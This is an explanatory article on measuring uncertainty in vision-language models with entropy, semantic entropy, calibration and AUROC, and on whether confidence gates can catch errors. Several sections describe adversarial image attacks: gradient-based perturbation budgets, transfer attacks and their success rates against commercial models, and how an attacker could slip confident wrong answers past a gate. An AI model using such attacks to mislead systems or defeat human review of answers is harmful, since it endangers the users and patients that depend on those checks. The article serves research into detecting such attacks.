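# Uncertainty in vision-language models: whether it predicts errors and whether it can reveal adversarial images

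## How a vision-language model answers, and how an altered image can mislead it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input, such as a photograph and a question about it, and writes text as output. VLMs include large commercial systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and many smaller models whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. People use VLMs to describe pictures, read charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. Researchers are also testing them on medical scans.

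A VLM writes its answer piece by piece, and at every step it computes a probability for each piece it could write next. The probability may fall almost entirely on one word or spread over many, and this spread is one common measure of the model's uncertainty. A model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong word, so having a person check only the uncertain answers can let errors through. Somebody can also alter the image on purpose to mislead the model.

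### From photograph to words

Most current VLMs connect an image encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient. For example, a user might send a VLM a photograph of a strawberry and ask it to name the fruit.

The image encoder turns the picture into numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Gemma 3. The picture enters at 896 by 896 pixels, and the encoder divides it into 4,096 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a long list of numbers for each. Averaging over neighbouring squares then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the picture of the strawberry becomes 256 lists of numbers, each of which counts as one visual token.

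The language model, too, represents each text token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. The projector, a small network, converts the encoder's lists into lists of the length and kind that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the question's tokens together as one sequence.

The projector can be surprisingly small. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained one with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion, without changing either of those larger parts. The combination scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test about pictures, and 42.3% when the images were withheld. Random guessing would give 12.2%. The projector therefore let the model use the images, but a good part of the score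 didn't depend on them. A language model can answer many questions about a picture from the wording of the question, and its answer looks the same whether or not it used the picture.

The details vary by model. In the Qwen3-VL models, the projector also compresses each block of four neighbouring features into one visual token, and the first stage of training adjusts only the projector (Qwen, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists limits ranging from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no separate encoder and instead uses a single matrix multiplication to convert raw squares of the image into input for the language model.

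### One token at a time

At each step, the language model takes the whole row as input and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (262,000 tokens in Gemma 4). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution.

Suppose the model has written "The fruit in the image is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three tokens have more than a negligible probability of coming next.

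| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| raspberry | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| apple | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The software that runs the model now has to pick one token. Two common methods are greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token (here "strawberry"), and sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, about three runs in ten would name another fruit. The temperature setting T changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering T makes the likeliest token more likely, while raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Lee and colleagues sampled from GLM-5.2 at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, after dropping the least likely tokens (roughly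 the last 5% of the probability). They ran the smaller Qwen3 models greedily.

Greedy decoding outputs "strawberry" whether the word had a probability of 0.70 or 0.99, so a reader who sees only the text cannot tell the two cases apart. Distinguishing them requires the probabilities or several sampled answers to the same question. Entropy summarizes the probabilities as a single number that measures how spread out the distribution is.

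Whichever token comes out joins the end of the row, and the next step starts from the longer row. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the image and the question. Suppose the draw produced "raspberry". Every later step now starts from a row that contains that word, even though the photograph has not changed. If the answer goes on to describe the fruit, words that suit raspberries become more likely, and the model may write them with very little spread because they follow so well from the earlier text. One unlucky draw can therefore lead to several fluent sentences that build on it. Reasoning models write out a trace of working in the same way before they answer, and the answer then depends on that trace.

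Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, used almost exactly this task to measure how much models depend on the image and on their own earlier words. They had four small open models complete the sentence about the fruit and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and they cut off parts of the input at chosen steps. With its full input, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named a fruit in 93.8% of its answers and the right fruit in 64.9%. When the researchers cut it off from its own earlier words, only 25.9% of answers named a fruit, and some kept repeating "the fruit the fruit". When they cut off the image at the step that produces the fruit's name, accuracy fell to 15.0%. The model usually still completed the sentence, but with the name of a popular fruit. For 179 photographs of strawberries, it wrote "banana" 104 times and "strawberry" 18 times. Cutting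 off the image slightly earlier, during the words "The fruit in the image is", did no harm.

### Altering the image

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered, often invisibly, to change what a model does. The idea predates VLMs, and *SORA* (2026) traces it to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which described imperceptible, non-random changes to a test image that could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. In an example from *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the open VLM LLaVA described a clean photograph as "A tray with a sandwich and french fries" and the altered copy as a man riding a skateboard down a ramp.

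Random speckle would rarely do this. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would bring the model closer to the attacker's goal. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million such values, so many tiny changes can add up. The simplest attack changes every value once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction the gradient gives. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and pull back any value that has moved beyond the permitted amount. The goal need not involve words. Liu and colleagues generate their training images by pushing the encoder's output for the altered picture as far as possible from its output for the original. The language model then receives visual tokens that no longer describe a sandwich, and it writes fluently about whatever they do resemble.

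The permitted amount of change is called the perturbation budget. An image normally stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 could end up between 112 and 128. The budget is written as a fraction because software usually rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1; 8/255 is 0.031, or about 3% of the range. The budget limits only the size of each change, so an attack may change nearly all the numbers. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ranks 2/255 as an extremely low budget, 8/255 as medium and 32/255 as extremely high.

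A budget limits how much an attacker can change an image, but it does not guarantee that people won't notice the change. Changes of 8/255 are often visible to people looking for them, although many papers treat them as invisible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), human subjects recognised altered images as altered most of the time from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. They had been asked to spot alterations, however, which a hurried user does not do. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images, reports structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures. The score averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and the paper avoids calling any of its alterations imperceptible.

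### What attackers want and what they have

The skateboard came from an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gets the picture wrong in any way. A targeted attack is usually harder because it has to make the model produce one chosen output, such as a particular sentence or the description of another chosen picture. Some attacks have neither goal and are designed only to make the model's next-token distributions as spread out as possible.

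An attacker's access to the model matters at least as much as the attacker's aim. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights and can compute gradients from the answer back to the pixels, which papers call the white-box setting. With a closed commercial model, an outsider can only send in images and read the replies. Such an attacker may try many variants and keep whatever works, or may build the image on a different, open model and hope that it also misleads the closed one, which is called a transfer attack. Papers label these cases inconsistently, so it is safer to check what access the attacker has than to rely on the label. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies transfer attacks as "gray-box", while *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes a transfer attacker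 who has no contact with the target model and calls the setting "strict black-box".

Attacks developed on open models often transfer to closed ones. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three open image encoders to alter 1,000 photographs so that each would pass for a different, chosen picture, with a limit on pixel changes of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when another AI model judged the attacked model's description of the altered photograph sufficiently similar to its description of the chosen picture. The attack succeeded on 76.8% of images with Claude Opus 4.6, 50.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 44.5% with GPT-5.4. Letting the models reason before answering changed these rates by less than three percentage points in either direction, which fits the idea that the damage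 happens in the encoder, before reasoning begins.

The attack's success rate fell to 23% on Claude, 14% on Gemini and 6% on GPT-5.4 when Yuan and colleagues used one open encoder instead of three. Their budget of 16/255 was also twice the 8/255 that many papers allow, and *RAID* reports clear structural changes in its own attacked images at 16/255.

### The confidence gate

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts a model's answer when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise rejects the answer or refers the case to a person. It is well suited to medicine. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes it as putting into practice an old view in medical imaging that a model is useful in a clinic only if its output shows when not to trust it.

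A system of this kind is already sold for breast screening. It is a specialised image classifier, not a VLM, but the same logic applies. The system scores each mammogram, labels the clearest cases negative or positive and leaves the others "unclassified" for radiologists. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about a million past examinations from Norway's national programme, in which radiologists had found 5,977 cancers. With the threshold set to label 50% of all examinations negative, the system would have missed 21 of those cancers. Labelling 70% negative would have missed 107, and labelling 90% negative would have missed 423. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice makes sense only because low scores do go with healthy breasts.

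VLMs have so far done much worse. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models single slices of brain scans and asked whether each slice contained a tumour or gross abnormality. The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100, which is a different signal from the token probabilities but can be used in the same kind of gate. The researchers used the correct answers to test every possible threshold on 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour. No threshold brought the error rate among accepted answers down to 5% for any model. When the researchers allowed 10% errors, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%.

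On scans of healthy volunteers, by contrast, the model InternVL2.5-8B stayed under 5% errors without referring any slices to a doctor, because it seldom reported a tumour. A hospital that had tested its gate only on healthy brains would have approved it, even though the model missed more than half of the patients' slices with marked tumour or treatment damage.

The gate therefore depends on whether the model's uncertainty predicts its errors, which can't be assumed. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that the answer differed between two sets of unaltered scans. It is harder to determine whether uncertainty still predicts errors when someone has tampered with the image. An attacker may try to get a wrong answer above the threshold, or to push so many right answers below it that the doctors cannot keep up.

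## What entropy, calibration and discrimination each measure

A confidence gate compares a score, often entropy, with a threshold. Researchers compute entropy either over the possible next tokens or over the meanings of several complete answers, and the two results can differ greatly for the same photograph. Calibration and discrimination are tests of a score, which can do well on either one and fail the other. Both tests require questions with known answers. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and discrimination measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

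### Entropy at a single token

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is that token's probability. With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats.

| Probabilities | Calculation | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.33 |
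| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 | 0.06 |

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum grows with the number of tokens, from 0.69 nats for two tokens to about 12.5 for the 262,000 in Gemma 4's vocabulary.

The strawberry example, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, has an entropy of 0.80 nats. Its entropy falls to 0.35 nats at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.02 nats at temperature 2. Entropies from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same temperature.

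Entropy describes the whole distribution before the software picks a token, so it is 0.80 nats whether the draw produces "strawberry" or "apple". It is easily confused with the probability of the token that the model wrote, which depends on the draw. The score for the written token is −log p, which is 0.36 for "strawberry", 1.61 for "raspberry" and 2.30 for "apple". Entropy is the average of these three scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the software draws an unlikely token, a gate that uses that token's probability may reject an answer that an entropy gate would accept.

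Entropy and the probability of the chosen token can rank the uncertainty of two steps differently, even when the model chooses its most likely token at both. A step with two tokens at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A step with one token at 0.6 and 400 others at 0.001 each has a higher entropy, 3.07 nats, although its most likely token is more probable.

A high entropy value does not indicate its cause. The photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell a strawberry from a raspberry (aleatoric uncertainty), or it may be sharp but show a fruit that is rare in the model's training data (epistemic uncertainty). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do not try to separate the two in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The difference matters less for a gate than for the person who receives the rejected case, because a second opinion helps if the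 fruit is unfamiliar and a new photograph helps if the first was blurred.

### From tokens to a whole answer

Entropy is computed at each token, but a gate uses one number per answer, so the token entropies have to be combined, for example by taking their mean or maximum. Suppose the model writes "The fruit in the image is strawberry." as eight tokens, counting the full stop, with an entropy of 0.80 nats at the fruit's name and 0.02 at each of the other seven. The mean is 0.12 and the maximum is 0.80. If the model then describes the fruit in another 32 tokens at 0.02 each, the maximum stays at 0.80 but the mean drops to 0.04, even though the model's uncertainty about the fruit hasn't changed.

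The mean is still a common choice. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, average the token entropies of a VLM's response and combine the result with three other signals: how widely the model's attention spreads over the image, how much several sampled responses differ, and the share of hedging words such as "possibly" and "might". They give token entropy a weight of 0.30 in the total. They chose the weights on theoretical grounds and recommend checking them by experiment.

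Researchers can score every token in the response or only those in the final answer, which in the example is "strawberry" alone, with 0.80 nats. The choice matters more for a reasoning model, whose response includes a long reasoning trace. Suppose half of such a model's traces conclude that an object is a bag and half that it is a pouch, and the model then repeats the trace's conclusion as its final answer. The final answer has almost no entropy in any single run, because the trace has already settled it, even though the answer varies between runs. To detect this uncertainty, researchers have to score the tokens of the trace or compare several runs.

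Token entropies can be added instead of averaged. If the model samples its tokens at temperature 1, the sum equals, on average, the entropy of the distribution over all complete answers. However, long answers nearly always get higher sums.

The probability of the written answer has the same problem with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and forty such tokens give 0.015. Many researchers therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which is called length normalisation. Both answers then score 0.9 per token. This assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation and note that it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

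### Entropy over meanings

None of these scores separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that mean the picture shows a bag, yet split that probability between "a bag" and "it is a bag". To address this, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning and ignores differences in wording.

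The first step is to ask the model the same question about the same image several times, with sampling switched on. Suppose ten runs produce "a bag" four times, "it is a bag" three times and "pouch" three times. Counting each wording separately gives shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an entropy of 1.09 nats.

Kuhn and colleagues then group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, checks this. It receives the question along with each answer, because "a bag" on its own isn't a statement that could be true or false. In the example, "a bag" and "it is a bag" entail each other and form one group. "Pouch" remains separate because a pouch is a kind of bag, but a bag need not be a pouch.

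The last step is to add up the shares within each group and compute the entropy of the totals. The bag group has 0.7 and the pouch group 0.3, so

semantic entropy = −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.61 nats

Merging the two wordings removed almost half of the apparent uncertainty. What remains is the disagreement between "bag" and "pouch".

The result depends on the judge. A judge that treated "pouch" as another word for "bag" would put all ten answers in one group, and the semantic entropy would be zero. A judge that failed to match "a bag" with "it is a bag" would leave it at 1.09. Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled examples and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure to match answers to a question about when a television service had launched. Some of the sampled answers gave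 a full date and others only the year. Entailment didn't hold in both directions, so the method flagged a likely error even though the answers differed only in precision. VLMs can easily produce such cases, since one answer may mention a dog and the next a spaniel.

Versions of the method also differ in how they weight the samples. The calculation above counts them. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting invented content, does the same, then divides the result by the logarithm of the number of samples so that the score runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the ten answers about the bag would score 0.27. The standard version weights each sample by the probability that the model gave to its text, so *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, requires those probabilities along with the samples. Farquhar and colleagues used counting because GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at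 the time, and they found that it worked about as well. Some researchers also replace the entailment judge. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a version that converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are close together.

Ten samples give a coarse estimate of semantic entropy. If a model would write "pouch" in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that none of ten samples contains it, and the estimate is then exactly zero. A single "pouch" would raise it to 0.33, and no value in between is possible. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten. Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Comparing ten answers takes at most 45 pairings, and usually fewer, because each new answer has to be compared with only one member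 of each existing group, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) and the original papers explain.

The entropy is computed for a question and an image, so it is the same whichever answer the system gives. Farquhar and colleagues computed it from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, then graded a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. If a system shows its user "pouch", the gate uses the same 0.61 nats it would have used for "bag".

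A long description is harder to score because it makes many claims at once. Two descriptions of a street scene can agree about everything they both mention and still differ in meaning, because one covers the cars and the other the shop signs. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. They computed the semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions to give each claim its own score.

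Semantic entropy is high only when the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, where another run might have produced a different answer, and they state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a number that the model writes as text when a user asks how sure it is. The brain-scan study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. Pesaranghader and Li suggest a follow-up question that asks the model to rate its confidence in the preceding statement from 0 to 1.

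Stated confidence and token probability are separate measurements. A model generates its stated confidence token by token, just as it generates its answer, and nothing in that process forces the stated number to match the answer's probability. A model could write "The fruit is a strawberry, confidence 90" even if it had given "strawberry" a probability of 0.55. The number also comes from its own token distribution, so with sampling switched on, the next run might produce 80.

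P(True) combines the two approaches. The user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". In the version they tested, Farquhar and colleagues first gave the model a list of its own sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. The token probability in P(True) therefore concerns whether a whole answer is correct, rather than the choice of the answer's next word.

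### What commercial interfaces make available

The scores differ in what they need from the model.

| Score | Token probabilities it needs | Answers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | All tokens, at every step | One |
| Probability of the written answer | The written tokens only | One |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | The written tokens only | Several |
| Semantic entropy, counted | None | Several |
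| Stated confidence | None | One |

Anyone who runs an open model can get everything in this table. Customers of the large companies can get less, and for some of the strongest models only the last two rows.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, software must not request token probabilities or set a temperature while a model is using its reasoning mode. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use this mode, so they provide no token probabilities. Developers can request them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning switched off. Even an interface that accepts such requests may not return everything requested. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested four earlier models. All four returned the probability of the written token, but three produced a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives.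 The written token's probability is enough to compute weighted semantic entropy, but token entropy also requires the probabilities of the alternatives.

*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini's interface on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Customers have since reported losing these probabilities on newer models. A developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported receiving none from either model, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. Another forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces the error message returned for requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and says such requests had worked until that day. Google could restore the feature at any time.

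Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's interface run on Claude. The service ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, but this doesn't prevent measuring semantic entropy, which needs varied samples.

A list of top alternatives gives only an approximate token entropy. If the listed tokens carry 97% of the probability, the missing 3% could add between 0.1 and 0.5 nats, depending on how many tokens share it. Pesaranghader and Li mention another workaround, using an open model to compute probabilities for the closed model's answer. They point out that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different things.

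### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right answers equals the confidence. For example, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. This definition requires a confidence between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly to entropy. An entropy of 0.61 nats, for instance, cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 70%. One can convert entropy into a confidence first, for example by sorting past answers into bands of similar entropy and using the share of right answers in each band as the confidence for new answers in that band.

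The remaining calculations use the ten invented answers below, listed in order of confidence. The last column gives the error rate if a gate accepts that answer and all the answers above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Result | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 1 of 4 (25%) |
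| 5 | 0.90 | right | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 7 | 0.80 | wrong | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 8 | 0.72 | right | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 9 | 0.65 | right | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 10 | 0.60 | wrong | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

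ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose ten answers are sorted by confidence into two bins of five. The top bin has an average confidence of 0.948 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.148. The bottom bin has an average confidence of 0.726 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.126. Each bin has half of the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.137. The model is overconfident by about 14 percentage points on average.

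Real test sets allow more bins. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used 15 bins with equal numbers of images. But overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within any bin. If a model gives every scan a confidence of 0.8 and is right on all the scans from one hospital and 60% of an equal number from another, its accuracy in that bin is 80%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero.

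Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE as a remedy for confident errors, which entropy misses. ECE is a single number for a whole labelled test set, so it can show that a model tends to be overconfident but can't flag a particular answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident errors, since one in twenty of its answers at 0.95 confidence should be wrong.

### Discrimination

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking: the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Three right answers rank above the wrong one at 0.93, five above the wrong one at 0.80, and all seven above the wrong one at 0.60. The right answer ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. Guessing would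 give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on text-only models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy matches the only confidence level it gives. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so the confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

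A model can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. Suppose half of its answers are wrong, and it gives each right answer a confidence of 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98. The AUROC is 1, because a threshold of 0.985 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones. But the average confidence is 98.5%, while the accuracy is 50%.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Subtracting 0.14 from every confidence in the table brings the averages of the two bins to 0.808 and 0.586, close to their accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, and reduces the ECE from 0.137 to 0.011. The AUROC doesn't change, because the answers stay in the same order. The same is true of any strictly increasing rescaling, meaning any rule that always turns a higher score into a higher score. Such a rescaling can fully repair calibration only if accuracy already rises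 with confidence. It can't improve the discrimination of the model that always gives 80%, because equal scores stay equal.

Temperature scaling is the best-known way to correct poor calibration. It uses the same operation as the temperature setting for sampling. After training, researchers use labelled examples to find the single temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the right answers. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1. Accuracy doesn't change, because the most likely option for each image stays the most likely.

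Temperature scaling can still change how images rank by top probability when there are more than two options. Suppose the model gives one image probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The first image ranks higher. At temperature 2, its top probability falls to 0.47 while the second image's falls only to 0.55, so the order reverses. This can't happen with two options, because the top probability then determines the other one.

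Tu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to 35 models, mostly ones that match a picture to a list of labels rather than write answers. It worked well, and using 40 to 50 labelled images worked about as well as using the full calibration set. It also worked when the test pictures were sketches or artistic renditions instead of photographs, with an average ECE of about 0.05.

### Answering only some of the questions

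Selective answering is another name for using a confidence gate. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

The last column of the ten-answer table contains such a curve. At 30% coverage the risk is zero. Accepting one more answer adds the confident error at 0.93 and raises the risk to 25%. The risk then falls to 17% at 60% coverage, as more right answers come in, and ends at 30% with full coverage. With a useless score, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%. Someone who can tolerate 20% errors could set the threshold at 0.86 and accept six of the ten answers, but would have to stop at three if the limit were 10%.

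Farquhar and colleagues plot the same information as accuracy instead of risk and summarise it by the area under the curve. That area depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If a model is 95% accurate but its confidence is random, the area is still high, whereas the AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC also has a weakness, because it covers all thresholds at once while a gate uses only one. Another score could rank the same ten answers with five right ones at the top, the three wrong ones next and the last two right ones at the bottom. Five right answers rank above each wrong one, so 15 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is again 0.71. At 50% coverage this score lets through no errors, while the score in the table lets through one in five answers. At 80% coverage it is worse, with three errors in eight answers against two. Farquhar and colleagues saw accuracy curves cross in this way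 on the GPT-4 biographies. Counted semantic entropy gave higher accuracy until the 20% of claims with the worst scores had been rejected, after which a version of P(True) was slightly ahead.

### What a fixed threshold requires

A gate with a fixed threshold works only if the wrong answers fall below the threshold and enough of the right ones fall above it. This requires discrimination at that threshold, which calibration doesn't provide. With the original confidences in the table, a gate at 0.90 accepts five answers, one of them wrong. After 0.14 is subtracted from each confidence, a gate at 0.90 accepts nothing, and a gate at 0.75 accepts the same five answers, including the wrong one. The subtraction changed the appropriate threshold but not the available trade-offs between risk and coverage.

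Calibration is useful when there are too few labelled cases to draw the risk-coverage curve, or when different users want different thresholds. If the confidences are accurate, at most 10% of the answers accepted at a threshold of 0.90 should be wrong, whatever the coverage. An operator with enough labelled cases can instead pick the threshold that gave an acceptable error rate on them, and for that purpose a raw entropy in nats works as well as a percentage.

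Both methods assume that the score relates to correctness in the same way on new images as on old ones. Ordinary changes in the images can break this assumption. The threshold that kept errors under 5% on healthy volunteers' brain scans did not work for the patients' scans. Tu and colleagues had success on sketches, but sketches are a milder change than an attack because, although they look different from photographs, they were not computed from the model's gradients.

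Every figure in this section is an average over a test set, but an attacker doesn't draw images at random from that set. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 10,000 images and gives 2,000 of them a confidence of 0.95, so it is wrong on 100 of those 2,000. An attacker who can find those 100, or make more like them, can submit only such images, and the model will be wrong every time with a confidence of 0.95. Adding 20 such images to the 10,000 would raise the expected calibration error (ECE) only from zero to about 0.002.

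Good discrimination on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will reveal adversarial ones either. An AUROC of 0.95 means that a random wrong answer gets higher confidence than a random right one only about 5% of the time, but an attacker looks for those wrong answers. Instead of searching existing images for them, an attacker with access to the model's gradients can make small pixel changes that raise or lower the confidence.

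## How well entropy predicts errors on ordinary images

The entropy of a VLM's output is correlated with its reliability on images that nobody has attacked, but less strongly than is commonly claimed. In tests, wrong answers usually have higher entropy than right ones, though the two groups overlap a great deal. Most AUROCs fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing, and an uncertainty score that works on one model or task can fail on another.

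### Token entropy on short answers and captions

*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) tested seven open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on four sets of questions: OKVQA (general knowledge), VizWiz (photographs and questions from blind people), VQA-RAD (radiology) and ADVQA (deliberately hard questions). A text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answers.

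Averaged over the seven models, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 on ADVQA, 0.63 on OKVQA, 0.64 on VQA-RAD and 0.65 on VizWiz. The models also differed little, from 0.62 for Qwen3.5-2B to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Semantic entropy took more than four times as long to compute and scored about the same, between 0.63 and 0.66 on the four datasets. On Qwen3.5-2B it scored 0.555, below token entropy's 0.616.

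The type of task makes a larger difference. In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared average token entropy with their own detector, a small classifier trained on the VLM's internal activations. They tested both on MiniGPT-4, two LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Task | AUROC of token entropy | AUROC of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
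| POPE: is this object in the picture? | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AMBER: questions about objects, attributes and relations | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| M-HalDetect: segments of long descriptions, labelled by experts | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Captions for COCO photographs | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Token entropy predicts errors fairly well on yes-or-no questions but is close to chance on descriptions. This is probably because a description can continue in many correct ways, so much of its entropy reflects uncertainty about what to mention next. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples, but its results show that the models' activations contain information about errors that token entropy doesn't capture.

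Zhang, Wu and colleagues also randomly rotated and blurred the test images or changed their brightness, without changing the right answers. On LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.53 on POPE and from 0.59 to 0.51 on captions. The trained classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.89 on POPE. Mild damage to the images, without an attacker, removed nearly all of the signal in token entropy.

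### Reasoning models

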